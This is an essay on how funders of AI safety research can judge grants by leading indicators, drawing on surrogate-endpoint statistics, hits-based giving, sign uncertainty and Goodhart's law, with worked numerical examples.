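# Leading indicators for AI safety grants whose effects lie years ahead

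## Why funders of AI risk research judge grants by early signs

A leading indicator is something a funder can observe early and treats as a sign of a later effect. In grantmaking, the usual examples are that the grantee hired the people it wanted, published the papers it promised, or found someone to use its results. Funders of research on the risks of advanced AI depend on such signs more than most funders do, because the effects they are paying for are years away and may never be traceable to a single grant.

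Grants for AI risk research aim to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, for instance because people lose control of a system or because someone uses one to build a weapon. Some of the research is technical, such as methods for testing what a model can do or for monitoring how it behaves. The rest concerns governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

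### Why funders cannot observe the final outcome

A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can estimate this within a year or two by comparing malaria cases in villages with and without nets. A funder of AI risk research can't make a similar comparison, because a catastrophe would either happen to everyone or not happen at all. The funder will see only what happened with the grant.

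The small effect of a single grant makes the problem worse, because a funder can learn almost nothing about whether the grant worked by waiting for the outcome. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is about 0.1, and a grant that works lowers it by about one in a million, to 0.099999. The chance of no catastrophe is then 0.900001 if the grant worked and 0.9 if it did nothing. If no catastrophe ever came, a funder who started at even odds on whether the grant worked would finish less than a millionth away from even odds.

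Forecasts of the risk are too imprecise to show the effect of a single grant. A funder could ask one panel of forecasters for the risk with the grant and another for the risk without it, then compare the averages. Suppose each forecaster is off by about one percentage point, which is generous, and their errors are independent. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.000001 would take about 100 million forecasters per panel. Real forecasters also read the same papers and share mistakes that averaging doesn't remove. Prediction markets wouldn't solve this, because traders have little incentive to correct such small errors. A trader who spotted a mispricing of one in a million on a price of 0.1 would stand to gain 0.001%, possibly after a century, and no one would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity dies out.

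A funder could ask each forecaster directly how much difference the grant makes. That avoids much of the noise, but the forecaster then has to consider whom the grantee will hire, what they will find, and whether anyone will use it, which already means working with leading indicators.

The grant can still be well worth funding even if its effect is far too small to detect. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, reducing its probability by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation. At a price of $500,000, that is roughly $60 a life.

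### From money to outcome

A funder can watch the steps between a grant and its effect on AI risk. The money pays for activities, such as recruiting staff and running experiments. These activities produce outputs, such as a paper, a piece of software or a briefing. Someone outside the grantee may then use an output, which is called uptake. Uptake may change how a company or a government handles AI, and that change may alter the risk.

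In a hypothetical grant, a funder gives $500,000 over two years to a small technical group that builds a tool for testing AI models. The group promises to hire two people, produce three papers, get one frontier lab to use the tool, and earn one citation in a policy document. Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that develop the most capable AI models.

| Stage | In the invented grant | When the funder could know |
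|---|---|---|
| Activities | Two hires | Within months |
| Outputs | Three papers | After one to two years |
| Uptake | One frontier lab uses the tool; one policy document cites the work | Near the end of the grant, or later |
| Final outcome | The risk falls by perhaps one in a million | Never directly |

The places on the chain are somewhat approximate, especially for hires. A research group hires researchers to write papers, while a training group's output is the people it trains. GovAI, a research organisation that also runs training programmes in AI governance, noted in its annual report for 2025 that alumni had gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Those jobs are much closer to uptake than the two hires in the table.

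Some made-up probabilities show what a funder gains by tracking the intermediate steps. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a lab adopts the group's tool, a 1 in 1,000 chance that an adopted tool catches a dangerous flaw that everyone else would have missed, and a 1 in 100 chance that such a flaw would have ended in catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give the one-in-a-million chance mentioned earlier. If a lab does adopt the tool, the first probability becomes 1 and the funder's estimate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. That change is too small to show up in any forecast of the overall risk. However, the other two probabilities are still as much a guess as when the funder made the grant, and they account for most of the odds against the tool preventing a catastrophe.

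Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written by Luke Muehlhauser around the end of 2020, opens with a historical example of grants whose full effects took years to appear. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report by Ash Carter and others on the control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the two senators introduced a bill to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. At the end of 1991, the foundations could have cited the report, the briefing and the bill as early signs of progress.

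Even so, the counterfactual effect is hard to estimate. Carter and William Perry wrote in a later book, which Muehlhauser quotes, that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them. The foundations' money may have improved the law or sped it up, or the law may not have passed without it. Nobody can count the thefts that were prevented, though inspectors can count dismantled warheads.

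### Hits-based giving

Muehlhauser concedes that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance with as much impact as the work behind the Nunn–Lugar law, and accepts that risk. This is hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. It makes sense where impact is heavy-tailed, so that a few grants account for most of the total value. EA Funds, which in 2026 closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund, expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional big success making up for the rest. This complicates the use of leading indicators, because counting kept promises would rate ten grants that all deliver their papers on time above ten of which nine collapse and one changes how every lab tests its models, even though the second set may be worth more.

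The approach comes from venture capital. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares grantmaking to investing in many start-ups, but adds that a bad grant can do active harm, whereas a failed start-up usually costs its investor no more than the stake.

### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser's post describes a subtler version of that danger. Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring growth and calmer politics, or it might leave too little time to work out safeguards. In such cases a funder is unsure both whether it can reach an intermediate goal and whether reaching it would make the final outcome better or worse. The second doubt is called sign uncertainty.

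Open Philanthropy uses an example to show how the risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. A second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000. The second grant is worth half as much as the first, even though it is twice as likely to do good as harm. A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

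Uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm also changes how useful an indicator is. In the invented grant, adoption by a lab raised the estimated size of the effect tenfold, whether that effect is good or bad. If the lab uses clean results from the tool to justify releasing a risky model sooner, adoption makes the estimated harm ten times larger. ARM Fund screens applications for roughly this problem, naming both work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes dangerous AI look safe.

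Muehlhauser reports encountering this problem more often in AI governance than in grants for technical alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At the time of the post, Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals it was confident in, because its expectations were still shifting. It put part of its money into research on which intermediate goals would be good, and part into developing people and institutions for the field.

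### The main funders in late 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying the new name better suited an organisation that works with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It is the largest funder of AI safety by a clear margin, but AI is only one of its causes, and it reports giving more than $1 billion across all of them in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, gives the following totals for AI safety, many of which are the compiler's best guesses.

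| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Much more funding may follow. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors from Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. The value of those assets depends on the value of the AI companies, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the older donors are also heavily exposed to AI companies.

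Growth has changed how grantmakers decide on grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from September 2026, its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation. When a funder spends less time checking a grant beforehand, it has to rely more on what it sees afterwards.

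### How funders say they judge success

In the same update, Coefficient Giving says that moving money isn't the goal and treats the dollar figures as a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding. It explains particular grants by pointing to track records. For example, it credits Redwood Research, which is to receive more than $70 million over two years, with pioneering research agendas that others took up. The update includes no estimate of how much risk any grant has removed.

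Smaller funders work similarly. At ARM Fund, an investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers add their scores, and the fund approves a grant if the average is above about 2.5 to 3. The team counts its early support for Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety, given through the Long-Term Future Fund, among its better past grants because the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people. Founders Pledge, in its 2026 case for funding polling and communications work in Britain, cites coverage the grantee had already placed in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and elsewhere. Audience figures and press coverage are easy to count but far removed from the final outcome. They are also easy for grantees to chase once they know funders are counting, a problem known as Goodhart's law. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on what its new fund supports and why,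 and asks donors to judge it by those reports. Coefficient Giving's staff have also written down forecasts about their grants and later scored those forecasts.

Ajeya Cotra gave the fullest inside account of such decisions in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published in February 2026. Her first burst of grantmaking at Open Philanthropy came after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, leaving hundreds of people without grants that its foundation had promised them. She made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, and in late 2023 she took charge of the technical safety portfolio. Cotra recalls that most decisions from 2015 to 2022 relied on heuristics, such as whether someone was a good researcher and cared about AI safety. She thought that was reasonable, but she also wanted an account of which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed and what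 would follow if it did. If someone pointed out that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had seen little success in four years, she wanted to have an answer.

Cotra also gives the case against her own approach. Forming such views takes months, during which the money goes unspent, and thoughtful people still disagree afterwards, so the funder spreads its bets anyway and could have done so at the start. She replies that the work changes the details of decisions, and that it let her help researchers reshape their proposals. In practice she compromised. She relied on the old heuristics to approve renewals and familiar applicants, and put her effort into one narrow programme, $25 million for tests of what AI agents can do. She doesn't describe the attempt as a great success, and she has since moved to METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Her account suggests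 that for years the most important leading indicator in technical safety was the researcher's reputation, which a funder knows before the grant begins and which the grant's results may do little to change.

Estimating what a grant achieves can be as hard for grantees as for funders. When a reader of *Forethought has room for more funding* asked for a rough calculation of what the research group achieves per dollar, the reply was that its work is hard to quantify.

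Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 earn to give, meaning they take well-paid jobs in order to donate much of their income. Six worked at frontier labs, and four of those six could not tell either, so closeness to the technology doesn't seem to have helped much. The group is small, and Future Matters has an interest in the subject, since it is a grantee in this field itself, with $301,600 from Founders Pledge. Governance work could also be achieving a good deal without these donors being able to tell.

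## When an early measure can stand in for a later effect

Doctors who run cancer trials have a milder version of the funders' problem. It can take years to learn which patients survive, so they often check whether tumours shrink instead. Statisticians call this kind of measure a surrogate, an early measure used in place of the final outcome to estimate an effect. They have also worked out when a surrogate gives the right answer, and much of that theory also applies to grants.

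### Prentice's surrogacy condition

Suppose that research groups that publish more papers also do more to reduce AI risk. The papers themselves may reduce the risk, for instance because frontier labs read them and change how they test models. Or able researchers may write many papers and also give labs good advice in private, with only the advice reducing the risk. A funder looking at past groups would see the same correlation either way, but paying for extra papers helps only if the papers themselves reduce the risk.

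*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, uses causal diagrams to distinguish three cases. A treatment may affect survival entirely through the surrogate, affect it only partly through the surrogate, or change both without either affecting the other.

The best-known condition for a valid surrogate comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserved the word for a measure that lets researchers test whether a treatment affects the final outcome by testing whether it affects the measure. In practice this leads to the surrogacy condition: once you know the surrogate, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help you predict the final outcome. Write W for the treatment (1 for a funded group, 0 for an unfunded one), S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome. The condition is then

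P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

If the condition holds, a funder should expect the same effect on AI risk from a group that wrote three papers with a grant as from a group that wrote three without one. The condition fails if the grant also led the funded group to do something else that affects AI risk, such as training a regulator's staff. Prentice also requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, since otherwise a treatment could change the surrogate without changing the outcome.

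A surrogate that works for one treatment may be useless for another. In Prentice's example, smoking habits might serve as a surrogate when researchers compare educational programmes against lung cancer, but not when they compare drugs meant to prevent it. Likewise, paper counts might be reasonable for comparing two research groups but useless for comparing either with a group that briefs legislators.

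How broadly the funder defines the surrogate also matters. Prentice considers using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening. The definition has to be broad enough that women without advanced cancer rarely die of the disease, yet narrow enough that screening makes no difference to survival once a woman has it. A funder who wants to use adoption by a frontier lab as a surrogate faces a similar problem. If a single trial run counts as adoption, labs that barely looked at a tool are counted the same as labs that rely on it. If only use in release decisions counts, the funder misses a lab that changed its methods after one trial run.

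The condition can fail even if the grant works only through papers. The following example adapts an algebraic one from Zihao Chen's *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) to research groups. A group writes S = W + U papers, where W is 1 if the group is funded and 0 if not, and U is talent that the funder can't measure. The outcome is Y = S + U, because talented people do good through their papers and in other ways too. Among groups with three papers, an unfunded group has a talent of 3 and an outcome of 6, while a funded group has a talent of 2 and an outcome of 5, because the grant added one of its papers.

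The resulting estimate is double the true effect. Among unfunded groups, each extra paper is associated with two extra units of outcome, so a funder who relied on this pattern would expect the grant's one extra paper to add two units, when it actually adds one.

### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) shows how to combine several. The index is the final outcome predicted from all the early measures together. If certain assumptions hold, the treatment's effect on this prediction equals its effect on the final outcome.

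The method combines two datasets, each of which lacks something the other has. For example, a recent trial of smaller school classes might have the pupils' test scores but not their adult earnings. Older records might include both but not show who was in a smaller class.

| Sample | Treatment | Early measures | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental (the recent trial) | Known | Known | Missing |
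| Observational (the older records) | Missing | Known | Known |

Researchers use the older records to learn how test scores predict earnings, and the trial to learn how class size changes test scores. Both samples can also include background characteristics from before the treatment, such as family income.

Athey and colleagues need three assumptions to combine these. First, the treatment must be unconfounded, meaning that nothing influences both who gets it and how they fare, except background characteristics the researchers have accounted for. A randomized trial meets this assumption by design. Second, the surrogacy condition must hold for the early measures taken together. Third, the two samples must be comparable, so that people with the same early measures and the same background have the same expected outcome in both. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability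 as two versions of one requirement, which is that the link between early and late outcomes must stay the same with and without the treatment, and in old and new experiments.

The calculation is simple if each early measure adds a fixed amount to the prediction. The long-run effect is then a sum over the measures:

long-run effect = (effect on measure 1 × weight of measure 1) + (effect on measure 2 × weight of measure 2) + …

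The effects come from the experimental sample and the weights from a regression in the observational one.

In the invented grant from the previous section, a technical group promised three papers and two hires. Suppose it delivers all of them, but would have written one of the papers and made one of the hires without the grant. The grant then added two papers and one hire. If each paper is worth 0.1 and each hire 0.3, in arbitrary units of benefit, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. A funder who credited the grant with everything the group delivered would estimate 0.9.

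The weights in a regression also account for overlap between measures. New hires write papers, so the weight on a hire should reflect only what the person contributes beyond those papers. A funder who guesses each weight separately can easily count the same work twice.

Suppose a lab also uses the group's tool to justify releasing a risky model early, as in the previous section, and neither measure captures the harm. If this path contributes −0.4, the grant's true effect is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, but the index still gives 0.5.

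Adding early measures can improve a prediction. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative adverts that clicks predict purchases, and then tries clickbait. Clicks go up, but interest in the product doesn't. If the advertiser also tracks how long visitors stay on the website, the prediction of purchases will probably be less wrong. The funder could similarly track whether labs that adopt the tool shorten their testing before a release, and give shorter testing a negative weight.

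A funder who can't measure the harmful path can still put a limit on the size of its effect. Athey and colleagues show that if the effect bypassing the surrogates is no larger than some amount in either direction, the estimate is off by at most that amount. If the estimate is 0.5, a limit of 0.4 puts the grant's effect between 0.1 and 0.9, so the funder can be confident that it is positive. A limit of 0.6 widens the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, so the effect could be negative. With no limit, and an outcome that can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size in either direction.

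### The surrogate paradox

If the harmful path in the example were worth −0.6 instead of −0.4, the grant would have an effect of −0.1. It would produce more papers and hires, both of which correlate with better outcomes, but still make things worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. A strong correlation doesn't rule it out. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that knowing the surrogate has a good effect on average isn't enough to rule it out either.

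*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging how likely a surrogate is to mislead. The first is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome might go together only because something else causes both. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome.

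The harmful use of the testing tool is an example of the first, and talent is an example of the second. If papers are correlated with good outcomes only because talented people produce both, extra papers don't improve outcomes, and even slight harm elsewhere makes the grant harmful overall.

The third is the easiest to miss. Suppose a funder supports 100 groups. At 70 of them, an extra paper would do one unit of good. At the other 30, whose work mostly speeds up AI development, an extra paper would do one unit of harm. Averaged across the 100 groups, an extra paper would do 0.4 units of good. But the 70 already have enough money to write everything they want to, so the grants add papers only at the other 30, one each. On average, the grants therefore add 0.3 papers and do 0.3 units of harm per group.

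David McKenzie describes a less extreme case in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, based on work with wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Women who have jobs at 23 usually still have them at 30, but a subsidy may raise employment at 23 only among women who stop working when it ends. Early employment would then be a poor surrogate, because it would predict a lasting gain that never comes. As McKenzie points out, an early measure works as a surrogate only if the later outcome doesn't depend on how someone reached that measure. A funder should have the same worry about a researcher who works on AI safety only while a grant pays for it.

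A funder who only wants to know whether a grant helps or harms does not need full surrogacy. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The last condition is the hard one to meet for AI risk grants, because it means assuming that whatever the indicators miss is not harmful.

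Where researchers can check, short-run and long-run effects rarely seem to have opposite signs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants largely agreed on this at a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms that run thousands of experiments a year. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. The exceptions tend to involve quality. For example, Facebook switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking formula, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

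This is only weak reassurance for funders of AI risk research. The platforms' best surrogate is often an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as this week's activity used to predict activity in six months, and AI risk has no such measurement. The exceptions also resemble problems these funders could face, since a research group can raise its paper count by lowering its standards.

### Testing the assumptions on AI risk grants

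AI risk grants have no observational sample, because nobody has a record of how much each past grant changed the risk. Without that record, nobody can run the regression that would supply the weights, so the 0.1 and 0.3 in the invented grant have to come from someone's judgement.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, is an example of such judgement. It estimates the benefit of four kinds of programme, including an undergraduate course and a set of research stipends, in "quality-adjusted research years". A reader who had looked at the model's numbers asked where a tenfold factor came from. Even if that question were settled, the estimate would still be in years of research, and converting them into a change in risk would require another weight that nobody has measured.

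A survey can measure how far experts agree about what is worth pursuing, but not whether they are right. For example, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, covered goals more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a particular project.

Funders also can't check the other assumptions without the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that, with samples like the two in the table, no pattern in the data could show that their assumptions are false. They could test the method on a job training programme in California only because they also had the long-run results. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) adds that even a perfect prediction in one study wouldn't guarantee a good one in the next.

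Treating the outcome as either catastrophe or no catastrophe limits the possible error, but the limit is too wide to be useful. Suppose there were many copies of the world, with the grant made in half of them and an average risk of catastrophe of 0.1 across them all. Even if the indicators looked the same in both halves, the risk could be 0.2 with the grant and zero without it, or the reverse. The grant could therefore raise or lower the risk by as much as 0.2, which is 200,000 times the one-in-a-million effect the funder hopes for.

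Grants also fail the requirement of unconfounded treatment. Funders choose groups they expect to do well, often based on reputation. If they compare the groups they funded with the ones they rejected, they will credit their money with papers the stronger groups would have written anyway. A lottery among borderline applicants would fix this. Without a lottery, a fund that scores applications, as ARM Fund does, could compare applicants just above its threshold with those just below it. There may be too few of either to learn much, but the comparison would be fairer. It would still measure only how many papers the grant added, and the fund would have to guess what a paper is worth.

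Renewals can also bias a surrogate index. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) notes that early success often attracts more investment, so an index built on past records credits the early measures with what the later investment achieved. Suppose an early paper adds 0.1 to the long-term outcome and tends to attract further funding that adds another 0.2. Past records would show a gain of 0.3 per paper, and a funder who applied that figure to a one-off grant would overestimate the value of its papers threefold. If the funder plans to renew, 0.3 may be right, but the funder must then count the cost of both grants.

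Even with good records, it would be doubtful to assume that past grants are comparable to new ones, because AI systems are doing a growing share of research. A grant that used to add two papers might now add eight, with AI systems writing the code and the first drafts. At the old weight of 0.1 per paper, the grant's estimated effect would be 0.8 instead of 0.2. But if frontier labs can act on only as many papers as before, most of the extra six will change nothing. If AI systems also improve the research, each paper may have more effect than before. The weight on a hire could also fall, because an AI system could do the same work, or rise, because one person can direct much more of it. Grantees who know which measures funders count can also weaken the link between those measures and later effects.

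Outdated weights distort estimates most for the grants that seem to produce the most extra papers or hires, because the funder multiplies the error in each weight by those numbers. In one of Zihao Chen's simulations, surrogacy holds within the new experiment, but the index is still biased because its weights come from an earlier group in which the early measures had a different link to the later outcome. Chen recommends refitting the model on current outcomes whenever possible, which a funder of AI risk research can't do.

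Chen's results suggest that serious errors may go undetected even when the final outcome is available for some people. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark effect only 7% of the time. Yet a statistical check for this problem raised a warning in only 11% of runs. A funder with a few dozen grants would be far less likely to notice such an error.

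### What funders can still use

A funder can't calculate a surrogate index for AI risk, but the framework separates judgements that would otherwise be lumped into an overall impression of how a grant went. In the invented grant, the funder has to judge how many papers and hires the money added, how much each is worth, what the measures miss, and whether weights based on older grants still apply.

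Writing the numbers down also makes it easier to see which disagreements matter. If a colleague reversed the funder's weights, valuing a paper at 0.3 and a hire at 0.1, the sum would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. The two could argue at length over that difference of 0.2, but the unmeasured harm of 0.4 is twice as large. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms tend to prefer simple surrogates for a similar reason: decision-makers want to know why a score moved, and they distrust an elaborate index that nobody can explain.

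The weights don't have to be exactly right to be useful. If they are all too high by the same factor, a funder comparing two grants will still rank them correctly, provided that neither has large effects that the measures miss. The funder would, however, overrate both grants relative to other uses of the money.

Funders can also estimate some of the links by choosing a nearer outcome, such as adoption by a frontier lab, which often becomes visible within a few years. They can then use earlier signs to predict that outcome. Suppose a funder has made 40 grants to groups that build testing tools. Labs adopted four tools from the 20 groups that hired an experienced software engineer in the first six months, and one from the 20 that didn't. The adoption rates are 0.2 and 0.05, so an early engineering hire has a weight of 0.15 in predicting adoption.

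Five adoptions are too few to support a reliable conclusion, and good groups may find it easier both to hire engineers and to persuade labs. But once the funder has adoption records for both funded and unfunded groups, it can test the surrogacy condition by checking whether funded groups do better or worse than unfunded ones with the same early signs.

The previous section put the chance that an adopted tool prevents a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. If the grant made the early hire possible, that hire would be worth a 1.5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe (0.15 × 1 in 100,000). A few more years of grants would give the funder a better estimate of the 0.15, but the 1 in 100,000 would still rest on judgement.

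## What happens when grantees know which indicators count

Once funders start to reward papers and hires, weights based on past grants may stop applying. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and some of the damage it describes occurs even if nobody tries to game anything.

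### Four ways an indicator can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which could affect the hypothetical grant for a tool that tests AI models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on a noisy measure. A funder who renews grants to the groups with the most papers will select groups that are better than average but also luckier with reviewers and deadlines.

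Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure goes outside the range in which the funder learned what it indicates. Among groups that write between one and five papers a year, the more productive ones may well do better work. A group that writes 40 probably works differently, perhaps by having AI systems run small variations on one experiment, so the link between paper count and quality seen in the smaller range is a poor guide to what its papers are worth.

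In causal Goodhart, the funder's own action breaks the link between an indicator and what it is meant to indicate. A frontier lab that adopts a testing tool unprompted has judged the tool worth its engineers' time. If the funder pays an engineer to install the tool at the lab, adoption is no longer evidence of that judgement, although nobody has misled anyone.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a grantee that must show adoption by March can ask a friend at a lab to run its tool once. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

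*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats regressional Goodhart failures as the easiest to correct, because ordinary probability theory shows how much to discount a noisy score. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

### How much to discount a high score

Suppose every grant has a true value V, and the funder sees an indicator M = V + N, where N is noise unrelated to V and zero on average. Because the noise is unrelated to value, the covariance of V and M is just the variance of V, while the variance of M is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of the best straight-line prediction of V from M. If value and noise are both normally distributed, this line gives the exact expected value:

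expected value = mean + (indicator − mean) × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of N).

With a standard deviation of 1 for true value and 2 for noise, true value accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the variance in the indicator. A grant that scores 3 above the mean therefore has a true value 0.6 above the mean on average. A funder who treated the score as the true value would overestimate the grant's advantage fivefold, and about a quarter of the grants with this score are worse than average.

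Choosing from a larger pool raises the top grant's score more than its value. The highest-scoring of 10 grants will typically score about 3.4 above the mean and be worth 0.7 above it. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 7.2 above the mean but be worth only 1.4 or 1.5 above it.

If all the grants have equally noisy indicators, the discount doesn't change their ranking, and the top scorer is still the best choice. When the noise differs, the discount can change the ranking. A grant that scores 2 on an indicator whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 has an expected value 1.0 above the mean, compared with 0.6 for a grant that scores 3 on the noisier indicator.

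### Heavy tails and hits-based giving

The constant discount depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. They are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is huge rather than because both are fairly large.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this in AI models trained on imperfect reward signals, but two of its theorems apply to anyone who keeps only what scores above a threshold. If the noise in the scores is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected value of what passes back down to the overall mean, so the funder ends up selecting only for luck. If the noise has a very light tail, as normally distributed noise does, and value has no upper limit, the expected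 value keeps rising with the threshold.

A simpler example, with rare jumps in place of true heavy tails, shows how much the expected value of a grant with an extreme score depends on what caused the score. The grants are the same as in the previous example, except that in one version, one in 100 has a fluke, such as a paper that spreads widely online, which adds 30 to its score and nothing to its value. In the other version, one in 100 is a hit, whose true value is 30 higher. The table gives the expected value of a grant that scores 30 above the ordinary mean.

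| Source of extreme scores | Expected value above the ordinary mean |
|---|---|
| Normal variation only | 6 |
| Flukes, one grant in 100 | About 0 |
| Hits, one grant in 100 | About 30 |
| Flukes and hits, equally common | About 15 |

A hits-based funder cares most about these extreme scores. A score of 30 is worth about 3 if flukes are nine times as common as hits, and about 27 if hits are nine times as common as flukes. A funder who applied the usual four-fifths discount would value it at 6 in both cases. It would do better to find out what produced each extreme score, which is feasible because there are so few.

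Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic failure in AI training. A funder could do the equivalent by not counting citations or downloads above some cap. That would remove the advantage of a fluke, but it would also make a hit look like any other good grant, which would be a serious drawback for a hits-based funder.

The theorems about thresholds also assume that noise is unrelated to value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true of real reward signals, and it may not be true of grants either. A group that overstates its results may get more attention because its work is less careful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that it can still be possible to push the measure too far when the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an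 application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of this gap determines whether pushing the measure further is useless or harmful.

### Rewards that draw effort from unmeasured work

So far we have assumed that grantees don't respond to the indicator. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when they do. An agent divides effort among several tasks. The principal sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on the signals. If the agent's cost depends only on total effort, a larger reward for one task pulls effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the reward for a task should shrink as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even when some of the work can be measured well.

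They illustrate this with proposals to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave pupils the test answers.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a research group has 100 hours a week to divide between papers, which the funder counts, and private advice to labs, which the funder can't observe. Each activity produces a benefit equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours are the most useful. A group that cares only about the total benefit will split its time evenly and produce √50 + √50, or about 14.1. If renewal depends on papers, the group may come to value the benefit from papers twice as much as the benefit from advice. It will then spend 80 hours on papers and 20 on advice, for a total of about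 13.4. The benefit from papers rises by 26%, so the grant looks more successful, but the total benefit falls by 5%. Tying renewal to papers is worthwhile only if it also makes the group work at least 11% more hours.

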